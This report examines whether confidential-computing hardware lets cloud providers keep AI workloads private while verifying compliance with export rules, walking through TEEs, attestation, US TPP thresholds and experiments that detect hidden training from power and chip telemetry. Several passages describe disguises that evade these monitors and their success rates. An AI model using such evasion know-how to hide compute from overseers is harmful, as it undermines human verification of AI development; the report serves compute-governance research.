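# Renting AI Computing Across Borders: Can Confidential Hardware Protect the Renter and Still Rule Out Prohibited Use?

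## The renter, the provider and the two promises

Training or running a large AI model often takes thousands of AI accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models and mostly designed by the American firm Nvidia. Many organisations that want these chips own none, so they rent them from a cloud company, which installs them in a data centre and lets customers run their own software on them over the internet. The customer may be in one country, the data centre in a second, and the data centre's owner subject to the laws of a third.

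In this report, the renter is the customer, and the provider is the company that owns or operates the data centre. The workload is the renter's code, data and models, together with the computing they use.

Such a rental calls for two promises that are in tension. The renter wants a promise that nobody else, including the provider, will see the workload. The provider's government, and usually the provider too, wants a promise that the chips are not being put to a prohibited use, meaning one that a law, licence or contract forbids. The obvious way to keep the second promise is to look at what the customer is doing, but that breaks the first. Some researchers hope that a set of hardware features called confidential computing will make it possible to keep both.

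### Renting chips and buying answers

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, publishes its prices for reserved time on AI chips. In August 2026 its list, *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, put one Nvidia H100 at $4.72 an hour in Tokyo, Mumbai, Jakarta, London and São Paulo, and at $5.19 in the United States. The newer B200 cost about $12.36 at most sites. At the Jakarta rate, a firm could reserve an eight-chip H100 server for a week for about $6,300 without importing any chips. Other deals are far bigger. Nebius, based in Amsterdam, is a "neocloud", a company that rents out AI chips and the data centres around them. It had just signed four contracts averaging more than $1 billion each when Reuters reported, in *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars* (2026), that it would raise its rates for selected Nvidia chips by 17% to 21%.

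Renting chips is different from paying to use someone else's model. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study of how cloud companies could help regulate AI, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) count a firm as a compute provider if its customers have enough control over the hardware to choose what it runs. They exclude services that sell access to a ready-made model.

The difference matters because the seller of a hosted model normally sees every request. A customer's software sends text to the seller through an application programming interface (API), and the seller's machines run the model and send back the answer. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that this gives the model's owner the text in readable form, which is a problem for anyone who wants to test a model with secret questions. Sellers also use this access to monitor for abuse. According to OpenAI's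 developer documentation, the company by default generates abuse-monitoring logs for all API use and keeps them for up to 30 days. These logs may contain prompts and responses. Anthropic runs classifiers, which are models tuned to detect particular kinds of violation, during conversations. In *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), it reported 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026.

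There are a growing number of exceptions. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it will keep neither prompts nor responses once it has processed a request. Its safety systems still evaluate each interaction, so OpenAI's software reads the request but its staff do not. A few smaller services go further and run the model inside protected hardware. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists Tinfoil and NEAR AI Cloud among them. The largest sellers have been slower to do this. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offers such protection at the point where customers send their requests, though both companies sell protected machines separately.

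A provider that rents out bare chips does not choose the model or write the code, and it has no classifier of its own between the renter and the machine. It could still inspect the renter's work, though. Cloud companies divide their servers among customers with a program called a hypervisor, which in a standard setup can read the memory of every virtual machine it manages (Gloria Z, 2026, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*). The renter therefore has reason to feel exposed, even though the provider ordinarily knows little about what the renter is doing.

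### What each side fears

The renter fears theft. Heim and colleagues list what a thief would want: the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its architecture, any new algorithms behind it, and the training data. The thief could be the provider itself, a single employee with access to the machines, or an outsider who has broken in. Large providers spend heavily on security, as Heim and colleagues acknowledge, but intruders have still got through. Trask and colleagues add the worry that a provider could run a different program from the one the renter asked for and send back false results.

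A foreign renter also has to worry about the provider's government. Heim and colleagues want providers to play a larger part in overseeing AI and to pass on information when existing law demands it, for instance under a warrant or after a breach of sanctions. For very large training runs, they think regulators may want reports without having to ask. This sounds moderate to a regulator, but it is the kind of disclosure a foreign renter fears. A confidentiality clause is little comfort, since the provider must still comply with a warrant. Heim and colleagues expect objections from governments outside the United States and warn that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, especially to foreign public bodies.

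The provider worries first about its own machines. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a three-way "trust dilemma" in which the model owner fears the host, the data owner fears both the host and the model owner, and the host cannot assume that a customer's workload is benign. The workload might carry malicious code or try to break out of its share of the machine into the rest.

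A provider also has to consider the harm a customer could do to other people with its machines, and who would be held responsible. Some duties of this kind are old, and laws against child sexual abuse material already oblige providers to detect and report it. Others are very new. On the day a US rule on remote access to AI chips took effect, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) urged data-centre operators and cloud companies to reassess their customer checks, contracts and enforcement risk. A provider would like to be able to show a sceptical official afterwards that no prohibited use took place on its chips.

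### The government and the chip vendor

That official works for the provider's government, the third party in the arrangement. The government worries about harms that neither side of the rental would suffer directly. The US rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), mentions models that help to develop weapons or carry out cyber-espionage. The provider's word is weak evidence for a government because the provider earns money from the rental. Evidence that satisfies the provider may therefore not be enough for its government.

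The fourth party is the chip vendor, the company that designs the chip and vouches for it. The vendor has its own stake because the same US rule requires chip exporters to look into who owns or controls their customers. The other parties all depend on the vendor because of two pieces of technology.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a chip that shields code and data from everyone else with access to the machine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) specifies that this includes the hardware's owner. Confidential computing means running workloads inside TEEs. Attestation is a signed report from the hardware identifying the software it loaded. It lets a distant party check what is running on a machine it cannot inspect, which is the situation *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes. The table shows who has to trust whom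 once a rental works this way.

| Who must trust | Whom | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Renter | Provider | Guarding the machines against physical tampering; keeping the workload running |
| Renter | Chip vendor | Keeping its signing keys safe, writing sound firmware, and not colluding with the provider |
| Renter | Provider's government | Not forcing the provider or the vendor to open the workload |
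| Provider | Renter | Keeping to permitted uses; not attacking the host machine |
| Provider | Chip vendor | Attestation reports that are true |
| Provider's government | Provider | Knowing its customers and reporting violations |
| Provider's government | Chip vendor | Attestation reports that are true; selling only to permitted data centres |
| Chip vendor | Provider | Renting only to permitted customers |

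Even with a TEE, the renter must still trust the provider for some things. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that the provider must protect the hardware from physical attack, and NVIDIA says that the provider can refuse to start a workload or can shut it down. For everything else, the renter must trust the hardware manufacturer. Trask and colleagues say that the provider and manufacturer would have to collude to break the guarantee, so a renter who thinks collusion unlikely can rely on the guarantee.

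None of this eases the provider's doubts about the renter. A TEE makes them worse, because the provider can no longer look inside a suspicious workload.

### The optimistic argument

Several writers think the hardware that creates this problem can also solve it. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a provider could not verify the finer details of a workload, such as the type of training data, without direct access to the customer's code and data. They thought that, with more research, confidential computing might let customers prove such details without revealing anything else. Gloria Z, who wrote on a fellowship with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, calls the choice between privacy and verifiability "perhaps a false dichotomy". If every run of a model had to pass through agreed access controls, safety filters and logging,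 and the hardware could attest that it had, nobody would need to read users' conversations.

Trask and colleagues illustrate the idea with an old puzzle. Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer, but neither will disclose their bank balance. One of them starts a TEE running a short, public program. Both check the signed report to confirm that the TEE is running that program, and then each sends in their balance. The program outputs which of them is richer, deletes everything and shuts down.

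The same method can check whether a renter's workload is a prohibited use. The workload replaces the bank balances, and the short public program becomes a checker that both sides have agreed on. The checker examines the workload inside protected hardware and reports only a verdict. The provider, or its government, receives the verdict and its attestation, while the renter's secrets stay inside the hardware.

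The puzzle leaves one thing out. Nothing in it stops a millionaire from typing in a false balance. A checker for rented chips has to examine the work the chips are really doing, and this is one reason why the argument needs more premises than the puzzle suggests. Spelled out, there are five:

1. The parties can state prohibited use as facts that a check can decide.
2. Attestation can show that the agreed check ran beside the workload.
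3. The verdict reveals nothing else of importance.
4. The hardware holds against whoever gains by breaking it.
5. The check covers all the computing.

The provider can rule out prohibited use while the workload stays private if and only if all five premises are true. The following sections test each premise. An invented case shows why all five are needed. A chemistry company in Jakarta rents chips in London to train a model that predicts how toxic a molecule is, under a contract that forbids weapons research.

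If the first premise is false, even perfect hardware can only certify results that don't show whether a use is prohibited. A toxicity model, for example, is useful to a drug company and might be useful to a weapons programme. If no fact about the code, the data or the amount of computing separates the two uses, the checker cannot distinguish them.

Suppose instead that the contract names a fact a program can check, and that both sides have agreed on the program. When the London provider receives the message "permitted", it needs to know that the agreed program produced the message and that the program examined this workload, not a harmless stand-in. The second premise provides that assurance, without which the message is about as strong as evidence as an email from the customer.

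The third premise protects the Jakarta company. A checker that reported the model's size, the source of its data and the progress of its training might settle all the provider's doubts, but also reveal much of what the company wanted to hide. Even the single word "permitted" reveals something, so the premise requires only that nothing else *of importance* be revealed. How much a renter can safely reveal will depend on the renter.

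Both promises rest on the fourth premise. The provider has the machine in its own building and might gain by reading the model. The renter might gain by forging a verdict, and the two might gain by deceiving the government together. Any claim that the hardware is secure therefore has to specify against whom. Gloria Z makes a similar point about international agreements. The usual adversary in confidential computing is a dishonest operator or service provider cutting corners for money, but a treaty has to hold up against a state that may have physical access to the chips and leverage over their vendor.

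The last premise concerns what engineers of such schemes call completeness. The Jakarta company could honestly pass every check on its declared workload and still do its weapons research on other chips, or on the same chips at another hour. A small gap can be enough. Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, in which 1% of the computing escapes the checks. That 1% is 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, which in a little under four months adds up to 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the strict threshold for training in a treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed.

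## What counts as prohibited use, and which facts would show it

A check can determine whether a use is prohibited only if the prohibition depends on a fact the check can establish. Some laws, licences and contracts exclude certain customers regardless of what they want to do, while others forbid particular activities for all customers. Most depend on one or more of four facts: who the renter is, how much computing it uses, what kind of computation it runs, and what the result is for.

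The London provider in the invented case could use its contract with the Jakarta chemistry company to refuse customers whose parent company is in an embargoed country, cap the rental at 500 chips, forbid training models above a certain size, or forbid weapons research. The table shows what enforcing each term would require.

| Deciding fact | Example of a prohibition | Where the evidence is | What the renter has to reveal |
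|---|---|---|---|
| Who the renter is | No customers with a parent company in an embargoed country | Company registers, ownership papers | Its owners |
| How much computing it uses | No more than 500 chips | The provider's own allocation and billing records | Almost nothing the provider lacks already |
| What kind of computation runs | No training of models above a set size | The code and the model, or signs visible from outside the machine | The model's size and design, perhaps its training method |
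| What the result is for | No weapons research | Data, outputs, and what people do with the model later | Its data, its plans and its own customers |

The evidence generally gets harder to obtain further down the table, and the renter has to reveal more. The order of the top two rows is debatable, because a provider can count its own chips in a moment but may spend weeks tracing a customer's owners through holding companies in several countries. The bigger change comes between the amount of computing and its kind, because evidence of the kind is in the workload rather than in the provider's files. The provider can still infer something from outside the workload, for instance from power draw and network traffic. Some of the evidence of purpose is outside the data centre.

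### The American rule on remote access

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). For years, these controls covered shipping chips but not renting them. BIS had advised in January 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud fell outside the export regulations, and it repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent the same chip in another country.

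BIS already had a test based on the customer's identity. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere outside the United States if the chips are destined for a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or "Country Group D:5", which covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts as Chinese. In the same guidance, BIS (2026) told genuine data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using the chips they had.

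The rule of November 2026 applies the ownership test to rentals. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by computing remotely in third countries. The new section, 15 CFR 744.24, took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the party doing so has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip computing power in US export rules. BIS will review applications case by case.

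The core of the rule therefore depends on who the renter is and how much computing it rents, the two facts that a provider can establish without inspecting the workload. The Jakarta company could rent any number of chips in London without triggering this section, because Indonesia is not in Country Group D:5, unless its ultimate parent were, say, Chinese. But a separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS regards as posing a higher risk of diversion. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies with US headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports.

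How much a provider has to find out depends partly on the meaning of "knowledge" in US export law, which includes an awareness that something is highly probable. Officials may infer that awareness from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. A provider does not have to prove that no prohibited use took place, so the legal standard is lower than the promise this report examines. But a provider that offered confidential computing to a customer with unclear ownership, and asked no questions, might have trouble defending that decision.

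The duty also continues after the chips arrive. If a data centre later starts serving D:5 or Macau companies above the threshold, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, needs a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale. Checking a customer only when the contract is signed is therefore not enough, because the customer can change owners and a small rental can grow past the threshold.

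The threshold applies to one data centre or to a group of "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A provider with half of a Chinese customer's chips in London and half in Frankfurt may therefore have to count them together. Morrison Foerster suggest that such providers consider separating the computing that serves D:5 and Macau customers from the rest.

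It also matters whether a provider must add together the computing it supplies to different customers. BIS's preamble refers to computing supplied to "companies" in one place and to "an entity" in another. Suppose two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 7 million TPP from the same data centre. They exceed the threshold only if their computing is counted together, so a checker would need to know whether to combine it.

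Providers that already served such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence. BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggest that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the method of aggregation.

### The threshold in chips

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. Multiplying by bit length makes speeds for different number formats comparable, so a chip that does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers has the same TPP for both.

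The version of Nvidia's H100 used in eight-chip servers has a published peak of about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

The 16-bit figure is about 989.5 trillion, and 989.5 × 16 gives 15,832 again. Dividing the threshold by this number gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

so 757 H100s are within the limit and 758 are over it. The same calculation for other Nvidia chips gives the results below.

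| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Fewest chips above 12 million TPP | Eight-chip servers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 624 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 |
| H100 and H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 |

These are calculations from Nvidia's published speeds, not official classifications. They use the speeds for "dense" arithmetic, as the export rules do. Nvidia often advertises a figure twice as high, which applies when the chip can skip zeros in the data. Using that figure by mistake would put the limit at 379 H100s.

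At the Jakarta price in Amazon's August list, 758 H100s would cost about $3,600 an hour. That is a lot for a university laboratory but little for a large AI company. At the same price, a $1 billion contract, roughly the size of those Nebius signed, would pay for about 24,000 H100s for a year, more than 30 times the threshold.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how fast a customer can compute, not how much computing it does in total. A renter can run 757 H100s, one chip below the American limit, for as long as it likes. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, a reasonable figure for a well-run training job, they would perform about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a year. That is about nine times the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty, and the renter would not have to hide anything to exceed it.

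The American rule may be right to measure speed, because BIS wants to keep certain companies from using very large clusters, and speed is a fair measure of a cluster's size. But "how much computing" has at least two meanings, since it can also refer to the total done over time. A provider can establish speed by counting chips, but to establish the total it also has to track use, and if the renter uses several providers, somebody has to add up their records.

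### Customer checks and pending legislation

Another American rule, from January 2026, sets conditions for licences to export certain advanced chips to China. One condition is that the company receiving the chips must use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). These procedures verify who a customer is and who ultimately owns it, and banks have long used them to prevent money laundering.

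The same rule treats the chips themselves quite differently, requiring an independent laboratory to test them before they leave the United States. The law firm Pillsbury notes that a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country may not control the laboratory, and that the laboratory may test a representative sample of each batch. A chip's speed is a physical property that an outsider with the right equipment can measure. After export, the rule relies on the recipient's physical security and customer checks. These can show who has an account but reveal very little about what the account holder is running, and a customer who passes the checks can still lend its access to somebody else.

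In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report any transaction in which a foreign customer could train a large AI model with the potential to assist malicious cyber activity. The reporting requirement goes much further than the identity check, because a provider would need to know that the customer was training a model, that the model was large, and something about what it might be able to do. The reporting requirement rested on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

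The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 and sent to the Senate, would give the Commerce Department explicit power to control remote access to restricted technology. The November rule works around the lack of such a power by attaching its licence requirement to the export or transfer of the chips, not to the rental itself. Wiley Rein reads the rule as considerably narrowing BIS's old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it. A direct power over remote access would let the government regulate a rental even where no chip had changed hands, but it would not by itself specify which facts a provider should collect.

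### An exemption that depends on what the workload is for

Under the November rule, a provider may need to know something about the workload as well as identity and amount, because the rule has an exemption. BIS requires no licence for "commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online retailers or social media companies", which pick the products, videos or posts to show a user. BIS says these functions do not pose the same threat to national security.

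Suppose an online retailer headquartered in China wants to rent 1,000 H100s in London to recommend products to its shoppers. The chips total 15.8 million TPP. Based only on where the retailer is headquartered and how much computing it wants, the rental would need a licence. Whether it actually needs one depends on what the retailer does with the chips, so someone has to check how they are used.

The customer's line of business is the easiest evidence to get, but it proves little. The retailer has a well-known shop, and shops use recommender systems, but a company like this may also develop large language models. Alibaba, one of China's largest online retailers, and ByteDance, which owns some of the world's most popular social media apps, both do. They are the sort of companies that BIS gives as examples of users of exempt systems, and they are among the most able to train the advanced models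 that the rule is meant to prevent.

The provider could ask the retailer to sign a statement that the chips will run only a recommender system. The statement would reveal none of the retailer's secrets, and the retailer could face penalties if it were false. If nothing else looks suspicious, the statement might well be enough to show that the provider had no "knowledge" of a prohibited use. But it is still only the retailer's word, and the government would have little need for the rest of the rule if it trusted what customers said.

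Technical evidence would be better. Many older recommender systems spend much of their time looking up entries in enormous tables of users and products, while training a language model is mostly dense arithmetic. A provider might be able to tell the two apart from outside the machine. But the difference has been shrinking because newer recommender systems often use transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to treat a customer's purchases as a sequence and predict the next item.

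A checker with access to the code and the model would do better than an outside observer, but would still have difficulty telling a recommender system from a language model. A recommender system scores every product in a catalogue and shows the shopper the highest-scoring ones, while a language model scores every word or word fragment in its vocabulary and uses the scores to choose the next one. The structure of the two models shows only that both choose from a list. The checker would have to establish what the items on the list stand for, which would require the retailer's catalogue and probably a good part of its training data. That data includes customers' purchase histories, which the retailer has strong commercial reasons, and perhaps legal ones, to keep private.

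The optimistic argument was made for this situation. The retailer might accept a checker that reads the data inside protected hardware and reports only one word. The parties would first have to replace "commercial recommender system" with a more exact definition, such as *the model takes in records of clicks and purchases, and its only output is a ranking of items from the attached catalogue*. A program could plausibly test that. BIS would also have to accept the definition as a fair reading of its exemption, because a provider that met its own definition but not the government's would still be breaking the law.

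The word "commercial" is harder to replace. An auditor could compare the model's output with what the retailer's website shows to shoppers, which would at least connect the model to a real shop. That would not help much with social media, because a system that ranks posts to keep people watching advertisements does the same computation as one that ranks them to spread propaganda, and a company could use one system for both. BIS's preamble lists "weaponized disinformation" among the dangers of advanced AI, but its exemption treats commercial recommenders as a safe category despite this overlap. A checker could confirm at most that a system is a commercial recommender.

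Finally, the evidence would have to cover all 1,000 chips for the whole rental. Suppose the retailer runs its recommender on 700 of them and trains a language model on the other 300. If exempt work does not count towards the threshold, the 300 chips come to about 4.7 million TPP and no licence is needed. If the retailer later moves 458 more chips to the language model, it exceeds the threshold. A certificate that a recommender system *was running* would be true in both cases, so the provider needs to know how many chips were doing something else.

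An official who wanted more than a signed promise would therefore have to ask for evidence about the model's inputs and outputs, a link between the model and a real business, and a running count of the chips assigned to it. The provider's own records contain only the chip count. A provider could avoid these requests by applying for a licence instead of using the exemption, and some may prefer to. It would then be giving up an exemption that the rule allows, because it could not show that its customer qualified.

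### When the same computation serves both purposes

The retailer's exempt system differs from the forbidden one, even if the difference takes some work to find, but sometimes there is no difference between a permitted system and a prohibited one. Officials call a technology "dual-use" when it has both civilian and military applications, and BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), a rule on exports to data centres, treats AI chips as dual-use. BIS describes AI as "a quintessential dual-use technology" that could improve teaching and the remote monitoring of patients, and warns that foreign adversaries want the same chips.

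The toxicity model from Jakarta is dual-use in a strict sense. A drug company that wants to discard poisonous molecules and a weapons programme that wants to find them could train identical models on identical data. If the checker searched the training data for known chemical weapons, a positive result could still come from legitimate drug research, because a model has to learn from examples of poisons to recognise them.

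The fact that makes a use prohibited may also arise only after the rental ends. The company finishes its training run, downloads the model and ends the rental. A year later, a new owner puts the model to a prohibited use. No check of the workload on the London chips could have ruled this out, because it had not happened yet. A contract can forbid such later use, and a court can punish it.

Regulators have mostly responded by relying on facts earlier in the list. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) starts from purpose, citing the risk that access to chips for training AI models could enable military intelligence work and weapons of mass destruction. It combines this with the kind of computation (training) and the countries involved (the D:5 group and Macau). The 2024 data-centre rule offers easier access to chips for "trusted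 end users" that meet certain conditions in advance. The November 2026 rule is also ultimately about weapons and cyber-espionage, but it relies mostly on headquarters and TPP.

Substitutes like these are easier to check and intrude less on the renter, but they cover some benign uses and miss some dangerous ones. A Chinese hospital group that rents 800 H100s to train a model for reading X-rays is over the threshold and outside the exemption, so its computing needs a licence, although a licensing officer may well grant one. The remote-access test does not cover a weapons programme run from a country outside the D:5 group, and a programme inside the group that rents only 700 H100s is below the threshold.

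The first premise of the optimistic argument is that the parties can state prohibited use as facts a check can decide. This is therefore true of prohibitions based on identity or amount. It can be made true of some prohibitions on kinds of computation, if both sides and the government accept a definition exact enough for a program to apply. It generally fails for prohibitions based on purpose. The Jakarta company's checker could truthfully certify that the model was of the agreed type and that its training used no more than the agreed number of chips. To judge whether anyone will use the model to look for poisons, the London provider would have to rely on other evidence, mainly what it knows about the company.

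## What a provider can learn without opening the workload

Without looking inside a workload, a provider knows the customer's company name and bank account, which chips it assigned and for how long, how those chips are connected, and how much electricity they use. A checker inside protected hardware is useful only if it adds to what these ordinary records show.

### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues describe four roles that a provider could play in regulating AI. As a securer, it protects its customers' models and data from thieves. As a record keeper, it stores information about who its customers are and how they use its machines, most of which it already collects for billing and maintenance. As a verifier, it checks that customers are who they claim to be and that their workloads match what they declared. As an enforcer, it restricts or cuts off customers who break the rules.

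Verification, the role that conflicts with the renter's privacy, includes checking a customer's identity, classifying a workload (as training or inference, for example), and estimating how much computing it used. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that all three were feasible, or likely to be, with data that providers mostly had already. But what they call detailed verification, such as establishing whether a customer ran a particular safety test, would have required access to the customer's code or data, and they considered it unacceptable to give providers that access.

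A TEE helps with the first role, because it protects the renter's model even from the provider's own staff. It makes little difference to record keeping. The provider can still enforce rules by closing an account or switching off a server, but it cannot block one model while letting the customer's others run. The effect on verification depends on which signal the provider uses.

### Which signals a TEE hides

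A TEE does not hide the invoice, the cabling or the current flowing into the server. Whether a signal remains available to the provider should therefore depend on where the provider measures it. The last column of this table is based on that reasoning, not on tests of machines running TEEs.

| Signal | Where the reading comes from | Kind of fact it supports | Still visible with a TEE? |
|---|---|---|---|
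| Identity and payment | Contracts, bank details, login records | Who the renter is; hints about purpose | Yes |
| Chip-hours | Allocation and billing records | How much computing | Yes |
| Number and arrangement of chips | The provider's inventory and cabling | How much computing; which kinds are practical | Yes |
| Network traffic | Switches and the internet connection | Kind of computation | Volume, timing and addresses, but not contents |
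| Power draw | Meters on servers, racks or the building | Kind of computation; a rough check on the amount | Yes |
| Activity counters on the chip | Software that queries the chip | Kind of computation; how much | Doubtful, because the renter may control that software |

Providers commonly hold a customer's legal name, identity documents, tax numbers and bank details, and the IP addresses its staff log in from. Heim and colleagues warn that a customer can fake much of this. For the largest customers, they suggest the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's real owners. This is expensive, but few customers rent enough chips to need it. A customer's identity is also the provider's best evidence about its purpose. If the Jakarta chemistry company has published drug research and has well-known pharmaceutical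 clients, the London provider has some reason to believe the company's account of the toxicity model, though this is far from proof.

Chip-hours give a ceiling on the amount of computing, and customers would find it very hard or impossible to alter the billing records behind it. Suppose the Jakarta company rents 500 H100s for 30 days. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak 16-bit speed and the number of seconds gives

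500 × (9.895 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × (2.592 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

This is over the proposed treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup>. But no job keeps chips at their peak for a month, and at 40% of peak the total is about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Heim and colleagues call the first figure a theoretical estimate and the second an empirical one. To calculate the second, the provider has to know what percentage of peak the chips ran at, which the bill doesn't show.

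The theoretical figure alone can rule out a training run above the limit. If the company had rented the same chips for three weeks, the ceiling for 16-bit training would have been about 9 × 10<sup>23</sup>, which is below the limit. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would double the ceiling. The ceiling may also overstate the size of any one job, since the company may have split its time among many small ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this kind of record keeping as deployable now. The main weakness is that each provider's records cover only its own business.

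The arrangement of the chips matters because training a large model requires them to exchange data constantly. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, argue that knowing which chips share a connection helps to test claims about a training run. A provider can also use the arrangement to limit the kind of computation a renter runs without inspecting it. If the London provider spread the 500 chips over 63 servers with only slow links between them, the company could still run many small jobs, but training one large model across all of them would be very inefficient. This approach doesn't suit renters with a legitimate need for a large training cluster, who are the customers most likely to worry a regulator.

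Network traffic offers a more direct view of what the chips are doing. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to show regular patterns of communication among the servers and little exchange with the internet, whereas a model serving the public receives requests and sends answers all day. Encryption hides the contents of the traffic from the provider, but the provider's switches still use each packet's destination address to route it, so the provider can see how much data is sent, when and where. It is uncertain how well a provider could classify confidential workloads from this alone. The recent experiments have concentrated on power and on the chips' own counters.

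### Telling training from inference

Many proposed rules restrict training but allow inference (running a finished model), and the two differ physically. To train on a piece of text, the computer first runs the model on it as in inference (the forward pass), then works backwards to calculate how each weight should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training needs roughly three times as much per word as inference.

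By the time Heim and colleagues wrote, researchers had used records from a university computing cluster to train a classifier that recognised AI workloads of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that this would carry over to a commercial data centre, where software and hardware vary more, and thought a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that nobody had yet systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguised their work, or published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Three experiments have since addressed both gaps.

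Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine counters built into Nvidia chips that measure things like power, temperature and memory use. They took readings every second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop part to the B200. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, they then invented ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to catch them. The hardest disguises were designed by studying the classifier, and it detected between 43% and 87% of training that used one it had not seen. When disguised training was spread over several chips, it caught at least 99.6%. This is encouraging because dangerous training runs would use many chips, but the largest machine in the experiment had only eight.

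These results assume that nobody has tampered with the counters. Rahman and Tajdari consider a cloud customer who controls its own programs but not the underlying operating system, and a data-centre operator who controls all the software. For the operator, they say the scheme needs counters that software cannot falsify, signed readings and a protected copy of the classifier. A renter using a TEE probably falls between these two cases. It typically brings its own operating system and the software that communicates with the chip, and the provider cannot see into either. The provider would therefore have to rely on the renter's software for the readings, unless the chip signed them. So the lowest-overhead way of classifying an ordinary rental may be unavailable for a confidential one.

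An external instrument avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 openly available language models and 25 other kinds of computing. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by between 28% and 69%. When tested on each disguise after learning from the other three, the classifier detected at least 99% of the training under three of them and 48% to 88% under the fourth. An additional rule raised detection under the fourth to at least 98%.

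The experiment used one chip, and it isn't clear that the same classifier would work on other hardware. Monitoring would also require attaching a probe to every chip of interest, or to a sample. This would be inconvenient but feasible for a provider, since it owns the machines. A government that doesn't trust the provider would need its own probes and regular access to the building.

Meters on a whole rack or building are more practical, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether they are good enough to detect training. During large-scale training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause together to exchange results, often about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls in the same rhythm. This rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so the paper adapts a method used in sonar and in the search for gravitational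 waves to track drifting signals. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, a data centre doing only inference would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly labelled about 3% of non-training readings as training, and each of its readings covers just 30 seconds. If that rate held in practice, a chip used only to serve a model around the clock would trigger about 88 false alarms a day, more than any provider could investigate, let alone report.

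Kimpson and colleagues deal with this by accumulating evidence over many periods and raising an alarm only when the total is strong enough. This produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a hidden training run. The most effective disguise they found concealed training in up to 73% of individual five-minute periods, but the test caught 87% of the disguised runs within a day. A renter could still escape notice, but in a small training experiment, the disguise required 93% more computing to reach the same result.

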